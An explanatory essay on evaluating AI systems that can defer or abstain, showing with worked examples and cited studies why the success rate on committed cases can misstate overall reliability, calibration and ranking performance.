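# Why an AI system's success rate on the actions it commits to misstates its general reliability

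## What happens to a success record when a system may defer

Many AI systems do not have to act on every case. A program that reads medical scans may pass an unclear one to a radiologist, and a software agent may ask a person to take over a task. Suppose a system met 1,000 cases, acted on 600 of them and succeeded on 570, a success rate of 95%. It passed the other 400 to people, so its record has no results of its own for those cases. The 95% is accurate for the 600 cases, but treating it as the system's general success rate assumes that the system would have done equally well on the other 400, and the record contains no evidence for that.

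There are good reasons to let a system defer. *The Utility of Abstaining in Binary Classification* (Balsubramani, 2015) starts with a general practitioner whose patient has ambiguous symptoms. The doctor can risk a diagnosis or refer the patient to a specialist, which takes time and money. A doctor who refers wisely will make fewer mistakes. But the doctor's record of correct diagnoses will then cover only the patients who were not referred, and most of those probably had clearer symptoms.

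### Terms, and their values in the 1,000-case record

In a *committed case*, the system acts or answers, so someone can score its judgement. In a *deferred case*, the system declines, asks a question or hands the case over, or something outside the system stops it, and its judgement gets no score. The record has 600 committed cases and 400 deferred ones.

The *deferral rule* determines whether the system commits or defers. The simplest rule is a confidence threshold, where the system answers if its confidence reaches 0.8, for example, and otherwise defers. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) divides such a system into a predictor, which produces answers, and a rejector, which determines whether each answer is given. It describes two reasons for rejection. The first is ambiguity, where the predictor cannot recover the right relation between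 inputs and answers in some regions, perhaps because the recorded features leave out something important. The second is novelty, where a case looks too different from the training data. In deployment, part of the rule is often outside the model, in a permission system that blocks certain actions or a reviewer who stops them. Anyone reading a success record needs to know the rule because it determined which 600 cases are in the record.

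Five rates follow from these definitions, and the record supplies four of them.

| Rate | How to compute it | Value in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | committed cases ÷ all cases | 600 ÷ 1,000 = 60% |
| Committed success rate | successes ÷ committed cases | 570 ÷ 600 = 95% |
| Selective risk | committed failures ÷ committed cases | 30 ÷ 600 = 5% |
| Silent failure rate | committed failures ÷ all cases | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% |
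| Overall success rate | successes if the system had committed on every case ÷ all cases | unknown |

Selective risk, the figure that papers on the subject usually report, is one minus the committed success rate. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points out that it estimates the chance of error for a prediction that has already passed the threshold, which a patient with such a prediction may well want to know. For that patient, 5% is the relevant number, provided that new cases resemble the old ones and the threshold stays the same. The silent failure rate, which the literature calls generalized risk, divides the same 30 failures by all cases, including deferred ones.

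The overall success rate instead measures how good the system's judgement is on all cases, including those it would defer. Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, call this the counterfactual score, the expected performance of a classifier "had it not been allowed to abstain". The score matters when a system tries to defer but has to act anyway. In one of their examples, a semi-autonomous car meets a confusing scene and alerts the driver to take back control, but the driver is not paying attention, so the car must act on the judgement it had meant to withhold.

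*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A calibrated system succeeds in 70% of the cases to which it gives a 70% probability of success. Calibration can't be measured from success counts alone, because they don't include stated probabilities. If the system had given 95% to each of its 600 committed cases, its 570 successes would match exactly. But a probability of 60% for each of the 400 deferred cases could not be checked, because those cases have no recorded outcomes.

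### What the 400 deferred cases could contain

Three systems with different overall success rates could each have left this same record. The first would have succeeded on 380 of the 400 deferred cases had it gone ahead. Its overall success rate would then be 950 out of 1,000, or 95%, which happens to match its committed success rate. The second would have succeeded on 200 of the deferred cases, for an overall rate of 77%, and the third on only 40, for an overall rate of 61%. An observer who sees only the 600 results and the 400 blanks cannot tell these systems apart. More cases of the same kind would not help. After 100,000 cases, the observer would know the committed success rate to a fraction of a point but still would not know how often the system would have succeeded on the cases it deferred.

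A system usually would not do as well on the cases it defers as on those it answers, at least where confidence drives the deferral. Balsubramani explains that a classifier abstains when it is unsure, so it would err relatively often if forced to answer those cases. Choe and colleagues note that the score on answered cases represents overall performance only when the unanswered ones are a uniformly random subset, which they call unrealistic. Deferring at random would also defeat the purpose of deferring, because it would not single out the cases the system is likely to get wrong.

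Choe and colleagues tested one image classifier with two thresholds, so that the stricter version answered only when its top probability reached 0.8 and the looser one when it reached 0.5. They used 5,000 pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in 100 categories, and a version of the Brier score on which 1 is perfect. The stricter version scored 0.06 higher on the pictures it answered, but the share it answered was 20 percentage points smaller. Its apparent advantage came entirely from the threshold, because both versions used the same predictor and had identical scores over all the pictures. The researchers had access to the model, so they could also score the withheld predictions. These scored about 0.60 for the stricter version and 0.58 for the looser one, against 0.79 for the classifier across all images, so the withheld answers were clearly worse than average but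 far from worthless.

That result comes from one classifier on one set of pictures. The size of the drop does not carry over to other systems, and its direction does not always hold. A permission system that blocks every payment above a fixed sum defers according to the stakes, and large payments may be no harder to judge than small ones. They could even be easier if large customers keep better paperwork. In either case, the success rate on the 400 blanks would match the 95% or exceed it.

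### Three ways for the information to be missing

To score a case, an evaluator needs the system's answer and an outcome or correct answer to compare it with. A deferral can remove either or both, and what the evaluator can recover afterwards depends on what is missing.

**Sometimes the system gives an answer, but the outcome that would test it never occurs.** Lending is the standard case. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls working for a company that wanted to use machine learning in microlending. Human loan officers had decided on the applications, and the company had repayment data only for the loans they approved. It could check whether the model was right to refuse a loan that an officer had approved, but not whether it was right to approve one that an officer had refused, because that loan was never made. The officer acts here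 as the deferral rule by keeping the model's recommendation from taking effect.

In such a case, an evaluator can get the model's answer at any time by running it over old applications, but the files don't contain the outcome. It matters whether that outcome never happened or just wasn't observed. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes a label that exists for everyone but stays hidden from one that exists only after acceptance. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test may show which, but a refused applicant has no repayment history on that loan to discover.

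**The correct answer is known, but the system's answer is missing.** This happens when a system declines a question on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with known answers. Choe and colleagues describe a buyer comparing two image-recognition services. Each has a free version that withholds some predictions and a paid version that answers everything. The buyer has labelled pictures and wants to know which paid version is better, but sees only the predictions that the free versions release. The obvious remedy is to get the withheld answers, either from the vendor or by running the system with the option to decline switched off. They can be scored immediately because the correct answers are already known.

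Whether a deferred case has an answer to hand over depends on how the system works. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish two designs. In one, the rejector screens cases before the predictor sees them, so a deferred case has no answer until someone runs the predictor on it. In the other, the predictor runs first and the rejector examines its output, so the system has already computed an answer and only has to log it to keep it.

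**Both the attempt and its consequence are missing** when an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with software tools, hands the task to a person before starting it. The log does contain the person's result, which can be mistaken for evidence about the agent. Suppose that staff take over the 400 deferred cases and succeed on 392. Human and machine together have then succeeded on 962 of 1,000, which may be exactly what the organisation wants to know. But the agent's overall success rate is still unknown, because it does not depend on how well the staff perform. To measure it, someone would have to let the agent attempt those tasks under conditions close to the original ones, and would need a way to judge the attempts. If the task was a question with a checkable answer, the person's correct solution provides a way to judge, and only the agent's answer is still missing.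 But if the task was to calm an angry customer, the agent can no longer attempt it under the original conditions once a person has calmed the customer.

When nobody can directly obtain the missing results for deferred cases, an evaluator may try to estimate them. The type of gap matters here too, because such estimates commonly rely on two conditions. The first is that results are *missing at random*, meaning that among cases with the same recorded features, deferral is unrelated to whether the system would have succeeded. The second is *positivity*, meaning that the system has some chance of committing to an action in every kind of case.

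The first condition is easy to meet for the declined benchmark question. Choe and colleagues prove that it holds whenever the test data are independent of the training data. Given the question, whether the answer is right depends only on the label, and the system never sees the label when it decides to decline. The condition may fail for the refused loan. D'Amour notes that human decision-makers may act on intangibles that no one records, so two applicants with identical files may have seemed quite different in person. An evaluator who treats them as alike can get the wrong answer without anything in the data revealing the error.

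Positivity is harder to satisfy in both situations. A fixed threshold defers every case below it, so whole types of case never produce a scored result. Under such a rule, Choe and colleagues write, the classifier "can perform arbitrarily poorly on its abstentions" without changing the observed scores.

### Where the problem came up before

Engineers, doctors and lenders each met part of this problem long before AI agents became a concern. Chow's *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions* (1957) let a reading machine reject a character and put separate weights on errors, rejections and correct readings. His *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rejection rule and a general relation between the error rate and the reject rate. A person can usually read a character that a machine has rejected, so the correct answer was usually available.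 In medicine it was harder to get. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects current work to verification bias, which Begg and Greenes studied in 1983 and which arises when only some patients get the definitive test. In consumer credit, *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) reviewed ways of inferring how refused applicants would have turned out, given that their true status "will never be known". Lenders still face this problem. *Reject inference methods in credit scoring* (Ehrhardt, Biernacki and colleagues, 2021) describes how a lender learns its score from a dataset that leaves out rejected applicants and then uses it on a different population. Econometricians had their own literature on selectively observed data, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) traces to Heckman in 1979 and Manski in 1989.

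In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues studied bail decisions, where the data show whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge released that defendant. *Selective labels* has since become the general term in machine learning for data in which an outcome appears only when someone made a certain decision. The term fits a refused loan better than a declined benchmark question, where the label is known but the prediction is missing. In 2023, Choe and colleagues treated these missing predictions as a missing-data problem, and remarked that the link between abstaining classifiers and causal inference had not been used before.

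## Choosing what to measure and finding the gap from the committed success rate

A person who consults the 1,000-case record may want to know how reliable the system's actions are under its present deferral rule, how good its judgement is across all cases, how well it chooses when to defer, or how much the whole arrangement is worth after accounting for the harm from errors and the burden of deferrals. The committed success rate of 95% measures only the first of these, and it applies only while the cases and the rule stay the same.

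These questions are easier to compare if we assume a value for the number missing from the record. Suppose the system would have succeeded on 220 of the 400 deferred cases, or 55%. Its overall success rate would then be 790 out of 1,000, or 79%.

### Four questions about one record

**How reliable are the system's actions under the present rule?** The 95% success rate is a fair answer for a customer whose refund the system has just decided. For a customer who has not yet applied, and whose case the system may still defer, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* recommends using the silent failure rate, which is 3% here.

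Both figures depend on the mix of cases. Suppose that 400 of the committed cases were routine refunds, of which 394 succeeded, and 200 were unusual ones, of which 176 succeeded. If the next 600 committed cases include 200 routine and 400 unusual refunds, the same success rates on each kind would produce 549 successes, or 91.5%. Changing the rule for when the system commits makes the figures even less informative, because a looser threshold brings in cases that the system used to defer, and the 570 successes provide no evidence about those. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) likewise treats accuracy on answered questions as a description of one policy at its own coverage, not as a fair way to compare policies with different coverages.

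**How good is its judgement across all cases?** The overall success rate of 79% measures this. Besides the car with the inattentive driver, Choe and colleagues give the example of a hospital choosing software to assist its radiologists. A radiologist examines every scan on which the software abstains but would also be unsure about some of them, so the hospital may sometimes have to rely on the reading the software withheld. In another of their examples, an agency auditing a system that predicts reoffending wants to know its accuracy for each demographic group, including people whose cases the system passed to a judge.

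A developer who optimises only for the committed success rate has no incentive to improve the answers the system withholds. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) studies classifiers that answer as many cases as possible while keeping selective risk under a limit. Predictions on rejected cases do not count towards that risk.

**How well does it choose when to defer?** In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) measure this in language models by treating each deferral as a prediction that the system's answer would be wrong. They add the share of failures that the system deferred (180 of 210 in the example, or 86%) to the share of successes that it kept (570 of 790, or 72%), then subtract one. They call this score abstention informedness, and here it is 0.58. Random deferral scores zero on average, because a system that defers 40% of cases at random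 defers about 40% of its failures and keeps about 60% of its successes.

A system can have a high committed success rate and still defer far too often. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight language models on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, some of which had no valid option. ChatGPT Astra was right on 54% of the questions it answered, against 26% to 38% for the other seven models, but it declined 63% of the questions that did have a valid option. Some of those refusals were probably wise, since the model might have picked a wrong option, but we can't tell which ones from a count of refusals alone. Zong and colleagues avoid this problem by asking the model for its best guess after each refusal.

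Calculating how much the whole arrangement is worth requires a penalty for each error and each deferral. The section on Chow's rule below has a worked example.

### Deriving the gap

Let c be coverage, a₁ the success rate on committed cases and a₀ the success rate the system would have had on deferred cases. The overall success rate is an average of the two, weighted by how many cases fall in each group:

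overall success rate = c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀

Subtracting this from the committed success rate gives the gap:

a₁ − [c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀] = (1 − c)·(a₁ − a₀)

So the gap is the deferred share of cases multiplied by the difference in success rate between committed and deferred cases. In the example, the overall rate is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.79, and the gap is 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.16, or 16 points. The gap is small if the system rarely defers, or if it would have done about as well on deferred cases as on committed ones. The record supplies c and a₁, so a₀ is the only unknown. With 40% of cases deferred, misjudging a₀ by 10 points moves the estimated overall rate by 4 points.

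The same gap has a second form, which shows what produces it. Give each case a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, and separately a 1 for commitment or a 0 for deferral. The covariance of the two measures how far success and commitment go together. It equals the share of cases that are both committed and successful, minus the product of coverage and the overall success rate:

covariance = c·a₁ − c·(overall success rate) = c·(gap)

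The gap therefore equals the covariance divided by coverage. In the example, the covariance is 0.57 − 0.6 × 0.79 = 0.096, and 0.096 ÷ 0.6 is again 0.16.

Survey statisticians face the same problem when the people who respond differ from those who do not. *Big data, big problems* (2021) sets out an identity that Meng published in 2018, in which the error of a sample's average is the product of three terms. In the notation used here, it reads:

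gap = ρ × √((1 − c)/c) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between commitment and success, and σ is the standard deviation of success across all cases. In the example, the three terms are about 0.48, 0.82 and 0.41, and their product is 0.16.

The number of cases enters this formula only through coverage, so a longer record does not help. Meng expressed this as an effective sample size, which *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) describes as the size of a perfectly representative random sample with the same mean squared error. In the example, that size is the variance of success divided by the squared gap, 0.166 ÷ 0.0256, or about 6.5. The 600 committed results therefore estimate the overall success rate about as accurately as six or seven cases drawn at random from the full 1,000, with the system attempting each one drawn.

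The formula still requires outside information. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) notes that the correlation cannot be estimated from the selected sample alone. Researchers could calculate it for surveys of COVID-19 vaccination because they could use the US Centers for Disease Control's figures on actual uptake as the truth. Someone evaluating a system that defers rarely has equivalent figures.

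Abstention informedness measures the quality of deferral and equals the covariance divided by the variance of success, or 0.096 ÷ 0.166 = 0.58. So at a given coverage and overall success rate, better-targeted deferral means a larger gap. If a system is very good at recognising its own likely failures, its committed success rate is a poor guide to its judgement on the cases it hands over.

### When the record overstates performance, and when it understates it

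The sign of the gap depends only on whether a₁ or a₀ is larger. When a system defers because it is unsure, a₁ is usually larger, so the record overstates the system's general performance.

If the 79% system instead deferred 400 cases at random, the expected gap would be zero. Its committed success rate would usually differ from 79% by no more than about two points, and only by chance. The gap can also disappear when deferral is not random. Choe and colleagues simulated a classifier that abstained near its decision boundary, where one would expect more mistakes. Its accuracy was still 86% both on the cases it answered and overall, because they had corrupted 15% of the labels at random, which made errors no more common near the boundary than elsewhere.

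The record understates performance when the system would do better on the cases it defers. Suppose the 400 deferred cases are large payments that a permission system held back, and the AI system would have handled 97% of them correctly. The overall success rate is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.97 = 95.8%, and the gap is −0.8 points. An understatement can't be large in this record, because a₀ can exceed the committed success rate of 95% by at most five points but could be far below it.

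### A rival with the worse record and the better judgement

Now suppose a rival system handles the same 1,000 cases. It commits on 95% of them and succeeds on 88% of those. It would have succeeded on half of the cases it defers.

| | Original system | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Committed successes | 570 | 836 |
| Committed failures | 30 | 114 |
| Deferred, would have succeeded | 220 | 25 |
| Deferred, would have failed | 180 | 25 |
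| Committed success rate | 95% | 88% |
| Overall success rate | 79% | 86.1% |

The original system leads by 7 points on committed cases but trails by about 7 points overall, so a buyer who compares only the committed success rates would choose the less reliable system.

The original system is also ahead on deferred cases, by 55% to 50%. It has the higher success rate in both groups but the lower rate overall, an effect called Simpson's paradox. This happens because the two systems divide the cases differently. The weaker group makes up 40% of the original system's cases but only 5% of the rival's. A higher success rate on deferred cases is therefore not enough to rank one system above the other, because the two systems defer different cases.

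The same reversal occurs with real models. Zong and colleagues tested language models on PopQA, a set of factual questions that emphasises obscure subjects, and told them to reply "I don't know" when uncertain. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and got 78% of those right, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite answered 70% and got 67.5% of those right. The researchers then made each model guess the answers it had withheld, and GPT-5 mini was again more accurate, by about 36% to 31%. Yet the reported rates give GPT-5 mini an overall accuracy of about 48%, compared with about 57% for Gemini, so this is also a case of Simpson's paradox.

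A forced guess may differ from the answer a model would have given if it had never been offered the choice not to answer, but the ranking is the same either way. When the researchers asked the same questions with no instruction about uncertainty, both models answered nearly all of them, and GPT-5 mini was wrong on 53% of its answers, compared with 44% for Gemini.

### Chow's rule and the cost of a deferral

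Neither ranking shows which system an organisation should use, because that depends on how much harm errors and deferrals cause. Chow's rule is the standard way to weigh the two. As Franc and colleagues state it, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the loss from abstaining.

Suppose a wrong action costs $100 and a deferral costs $20, including staff time, delay and any mistakes the staff make. If the system acts on a case with an 85% chance of success, the expected loss is $15, so it should act. At a 70% chance of success, the expected loss is $30, so it should defer. The system should defer when the chance of failure is above 20%, which is the cost of a deferral divided by the cost of a wrong action.

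Over the 1,000 cases, the original system costs 30 × $100 + 400 × $20 = $11,000. The rival costs 114 × $100 + 50 × $20 = $12,400, so the original system is cheaper despite its weaker judgement. If a deferral costs $30 instead, the original system costs $15,000 and the rival costs $12,900, so the rival is cheaper. The two systems cost the same when a deferral costs $24.

None of these totals uses a₀, so if the organisation knows its costs, it can value the present arrangement from coverage and the committed success rate alone. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores language models in an equivalent way. With a threshold τ, a correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ and an abstention earns nothing. The average score is then coverage × (committed success rate − τ), which is positive only if the committed success rate exceeds the threshold. With τ at 0.8, which matches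 the $20 deferral, the original system scores 0.09 and the rival 0.076. Multiplying these scores by $100 and 1,000 cases gives the savings of $9,000 and $7,600 compared with deferring everything.

Whether a different deferral rule would be worth more depends on a₀, the success rate the system would have had on the cases it deferred. At $20 each, the original system's 400 deferrals cost $8,000 and prevent 180 failures worth $18,000. If the system would have succeeded on 97% of those cases, the same $8,000 would prevent only 12 failures, worth $1,200, and the deferrals would look wasteful.

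They may still be sensible if errors on those cases cost more. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that can vary from case to case. If a mistaken large payment costs $10,000 and a review still costs $20, deferral is cheaper once the chance of failure exceeds 0.2%. The system then sends a large payment with a 97% chance of success to a person but issues an ordinary refund with an 85% chance. So a well-designed rule can produce a committed success rate that understates the system's general performance.

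The main objection to the rule is that errors and rejections are often hard to weigh against each other. Franc and colleagues point out that they may come in different physical units, as when a hospital has to compare a missed tumour with an hour of a radiologist's time. One alternative is to set a maximum selective risk and seek the highest coverage within it. Another is to set a minimum coverage and seek the lowest selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, in which the system answers when its expected loss is below a threshold and rejects when it is above. An organisation that limits selective risk to 5% has therefore implicitly assigned a loss to rejection.

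Some systems can be compared without deciding how bad a deferral is relative to an error. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) identifies three such cases, assuming that a deferral is never worse than an error. If two systems defer equally often, the one with more committed successes is better. If they have equally many committed successes, the one that defers more is better, because it has fewer committed failures. If they have equally many committed failures, the one that defers less is better. The original system and its rival differ on all three counts, so the choice between them depends on how bad a deferral is relative to an error.

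### Should a system get credit for good answers it withholds?

Researchers disagree about how a withheld answer should affect a system's score. Condessa and colleagues propose *classification quality*, the share of all cases in which the system either commits to a correct answer or withholds a wrong one. Withholding a correct answer therefore lowers the score. For the original system, classification quality is (570 + 180) ÷ 1,000 = 75%.

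A deferral rule is meant to separate right answers from wrong ones, so stopping a right answer counts as a mistake. *Robust hyperspectral image classification with rejection fields* (2015) interprets a quality of 75% as meaning that the system makes as many correct decisions as a classifier that never rejects and is right 75% of the time. By that standard, the original system would do better if it never deferred, because its deferrals stopped 220 right answers and only 180 wrong ones. Without them, it would be right 79% of the time.

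Yet with errors at $100 and deferrals at $20, deferring saved money. Committing on every case would have produced 210 failures and cost $21,000, compared with $11,000 with deferral. The two results differ because classification quality implicitly fixes the cost of a deferral relative to an error. For a single classifier, the results of Condessa and colleagues imply that quality ranks deferral rules exactly as Chow's cost does when a deferral costs half as much as an error. At $50 per deferral, the original system would cost $23,000 with its deferral rule and $21,000 without it.

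Choe and colleagues object that classification quality rewards bad predictions on withheld cases. In their example, two classifiers use the same abstention mechanism on 100 cases. Both are right on all 50 cases in one half of the data. In the other half, each answers 10 cases and withholds 40, but one classifier is right 80% of the time and the other 60%, counting the withheld predictions. The first classifier is therefore right on 90% of all cases and the second on 80%, yet the first scores 66% on classification quality and the second 72%.

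The three systems that could have produced the original 1,000-case record show the conflict most clearly, because their results on committed cases are identical.

| Successes the system would have had on the 400 deferred cases | Overall success rate | Classification quality |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 95% | 59% |
| 200 | 77% | 77% |
| 40 | 61% | 93% |

The two measures rank the systems in opposite orders. With the committed results fixed, they always add up to the same total, here 154%, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount.

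Most of the disagreement disappears once we use each measure for its own purpose. The overall success rate measures the system's judgement, and it is the right measure when someone may use the withheld answers. Classification quality measures how well the system chooses when to defer. Condessa and colleagues set requirements for measures that judge a rejection mechanism *given a classifier*. With the classifier fixed, nobody can raise the score by making its answers worse. Choe and colleagues accept that this view is relevant to training abstention rules, and they leave the choice of score to the use case. Their objection applies when someone uses classification quality to compare systems with different predictors, because part of the difference may come from how bad the withheld answers are.

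The overall success rate can also mislead a buyer. If an organisation always sends deferred cases to staff and discards the system's answers to them, a system with 380 hidden successes has so far been as useful as one with 40, and has cost the same. The hidden successes are worth paying for only if the organisation might use them, either as a backup or by letting the system commit more often.

A single score can hide important differences in how well systems defer. Condessa and colleagues also define *rejection quality*, the ratio of wrong to right answers among deferred cases divided by the same ratio among all cases. It is about 3.1 for the original system and 6.2 for the rival, although the rival deferred only 25 of its 139 failures. Hendrickx and colleagues warn that this measure favours systems that reject only a very small fraction of cases. Abstention informedness gives the opposite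 ranking, 0.58 for the original system and 0.15 for the rival. An evaluator does better to report the two shares used to calculate informedness, which are the share of failures deferred and the share of successes kept. These are 86% and 72% for the original system, and 18% and 97% for the rival.

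## Checking calibration when only committed predictions are resolved

To check calibration, we have to compare the system's 95% success rate on committed cases (570 of 600) with the probabilities it stated. If it stated 99% each time, we would expect about 6 failures. It failed 30 times, five times as often as expected, so it was overconfident. If it stated 80% each time, we would expect about 120 failures, and the same 30 failures would mean it was much too cautious.

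With the earlier costs of $100 per error and $20 per deferral, the system should act whenever its chance of success is above 80%. An overconfident system will act on cases it should defer, while underconfidence leads to unnecessary deferrals.

A system's average stated probability can match its overall success rate even when the system is poorly calibrated. Suppose it stated 99% on 300 cases and 91% on another 300, for an average of 95%. If it succeeded on 273 of the first group and 297 of the second, its overall success rate is also 95%, but both groups are off by 8 points and the system did better where it was less confident. An evaluator therefore needs a *calibration curve*, which groups cases by stated probability and plots the success rate of each group. For a calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal.

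### When only stated confidence decides

Suppose the system commits whenever it states at least 80%, and nothing else affects the decision. Every case at the 90% level is then a committed case, so the curve at that level rests on all the relevant evidence. In symbols, for any level p at or above the threshold:

P(success | stated p, committed) = P(success | stated p)

The equation also holds if the system commits to a random half of its 90% forecasts. The evaluator gets fewer results, but they are a representative sample of the 90% forecasts.

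There are no results below 80%. If the system stated 60% on each of its 400 deferred cases, those forecasts could be 5 or 50 points too high, and the curve above 80% would be the same. Extending the curve below 80% would require assuming its shape there.

When questions have known answers, researchers can also check the confidence scores of answers the system would withhold. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* measures the quality of a model's confidence scores on all its valid candidate answers, including those that would later be withheld under the threshold.

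### When a warning sign also decides

Many deferral rules use information that the stated probability leaves out. Suppose an AI system handles refunds, and a permission system holds back any refund to an account opened in the past week. The AI system ignores the account's age when it states its probability, so a new account is a warning sign that affects only deferral.

The system might assign a 70% chance of success to each of 200 refunds. Half carry the warning sign, and the system would succeed on 50% of those and 90% of the rest. Its overall success rate would be 70%, so the forecast is calibrated. But the permission system defers the half with the warning sign, and the system succeeds on 90% of the remaining cases, which makes the forecast look underconfident by 20 percentage points.

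The distortion can also hide overconfidence. Suppose the system forecasts a 90% chance of success in every case, but would succeed on 60% of flagged cases and 90% of unflagged ones. With equal numbers of each, the true rate is 75%, so the forecasts are overconfident by 15 points. Once the permission system removes the flagged cases, the forecasts look perfectly calibrated.

| Stated probability | Success with warning sign | Success without it | Success on all cases | Success on committed cases |
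|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 90% | 70% | 90% |
| 90% | 60% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

The earlier formula for the gap, the deferred share times the difference in success rate, applies separately at each confidence level. It gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 points in the first example and 0.5 × 0.3 = 15 points in the second.

These errors do harm when someone acts on the curve. A developer who sees the first result might raise the 70% forecasts to 90%. If the organisation later drops its restriction on new accounts, the adjusted forecasts will be 20 points too high. In the second example nobody would adjust the forecasts, and dropping the restriction would expose the overconfidence.

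A reviewer who can spot failures directly has a similar effect. Suppose a system predicts a 70% chance of success for each of 100 cases, and 30 would fail. The reviewer stops 15 of those failures and none of the successes. The record then shows 70 successes in 85 cases, or 82%, even though the 70% forecast was calibrated.

The calibration curve observed on committed cases may still be the right one for someone who only ever sees those cases. In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) define *selective calibration* as agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies among the cases a system accepts. They train a second model to reject cases where the first model's probabilities seem unreliable. On image classification and lung cancer risk, this produced lower calibration error on accepted cases than rejecting the least confident cases did.

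Fisch and colleagues give an example in which a forecast is exactly right when a second feature is 1 and too low when it is 0. Rejecting every case where the feature is 0 leaves a perfectly calibrated set, although the forecasts have not changed. A good calibration curve on committed cases is therefore evidence about the forecaster and the deferral rule together. It is evidence about the forecaster alone only if the rule's decisions add no information about success beyond the stated confidence.

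### What selection does to measures of ranking

Evaluators also want to know whether higher scores go with better outcomes, even if the probabilities are inaccurate. The usual measure is *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a medical risk score, it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. AUROC is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking.

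Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated how missing outcomes affect such measures. They generated 10,000 cases and gave a model the exact probability of a positive outcome in each. They then hid outcomes in five patterns and recalculated the model's scores from the remaining cases.

| Outcomes that remain visible | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration curve |
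|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| A random half | 0.75 | 0.84 | Correct |
| Mostly hard cases, with probabilities near 50% | 0.63 | 0.68 | Correct, with few confident cases |
| Mostly easy cases, with probabilities near 0% or 100% | 0.85 | 0.91 | Correct, with few cases near 50% |
| All negatives and half the positives | 0.75 | 0.84 | Forecasts look too high |
| All positives and half the negatives | 0.75 | 0.84 | Forecasts look too low |

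Selecting easy or hard cases changed AUROC, which measures ranking, but not the calibration curve, while selecting by outcome changed the calibration curve but not AUROC. A good result on one measure therefore doesn't guarantee that the other is free of distortion.

When selection depends only on observed features, calibration estimates remain accurate if the model's probabilities already take full account of those features. Corbin and colleagues state this conclusion without that condition, which the model in their simulation met. In the refund example, the forecast ignores account age even though it is in the files, so selecting on account age distorts the calibration curve.

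They also studied a realistic case, using Stanford hospital records to train three models that predict whether a blood test will come back abnormal. They simulated a tool that advises against ordering a test when the model predicts the result with near certainty. If clinicians comply, the easiest cases have no test results. AUROC calculated from the patients who were still tested then fell up to 20% below the true figure, which could lead a hospital to scrap a tool that was working as intended.

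A system that acts only when it is confident acts mostly on easy cases, so its AUROC for telling positive from negative outcomes will tend to look too high. But evaluators often use AUROC instead to measure how well confidence separates the system's own successes from its failures. A confidence threshold usually lowers this AUROC, because it removes the low-confidence cases that are easiest to tell apart from the rest.

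Suppose a calibrated system handles 100 cases at each of four confidence levels (95%, 85%, 65% and 55%). Over all 400 cases, a random success has higher confidence than a random failure about 73% of the time, counting ties as half. If the system commits only at the top two levels, the figure falls to about 64%. It falls because the committed cases span a narrower range of confidence, even though the system's confidence is as informative as before.

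Results from real classifiers can also be less regular than those from the simulation. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026) examined models that detect clinical conditions and found that AUROC on accepted cases often stagnated or fell as the models rejected more of the uncertain cases. At extreme thresholds it collapsed, because almost all the remaining cases belonged to one class. The problem was worst for conditions where the models' probabilities were badly calibrated on the rarer class.

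In heart medicine, selection has been linked to a reversed ranking. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* trained three models on electrocardiograms from patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which of these patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed, with an AUROC between 0.740 and 0.770. Among untested patients, AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than chance.

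The paper's explanation is that doctors usually sent patients with a normal-looking ECG for catheterisation only if their symptoms or blood tests were alarming, and the models did not have access to that information. Among tested patients, a normal ECG was therefore associated with hidden disease, and the models learned to treat it as a sign of risk. The comparison is imperfect because untested patients had no catheterisation results, so the paper used deaths and other serious cardiac events within 30 days for them. But the paper's simulations, which used the same outcome for both groups, produced the same kind of reversal.

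### The optimizer's curse

Confidence estimates contain errors, so a system that commits on its highest estimates selects many that are too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option tends to turn out worse than estimated.

Suppose three options are equally good, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The highest of the three estimates will exceed the true value by 0.85 units on average. In a correction to their paper, Smith and Winkler (2007) showed that this average overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than they had first reported. It is 0.54 units when the true values are one unit apart, even though the decision-maker picks the best option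 73% of the time, and 0.07 units when they are three units apart.

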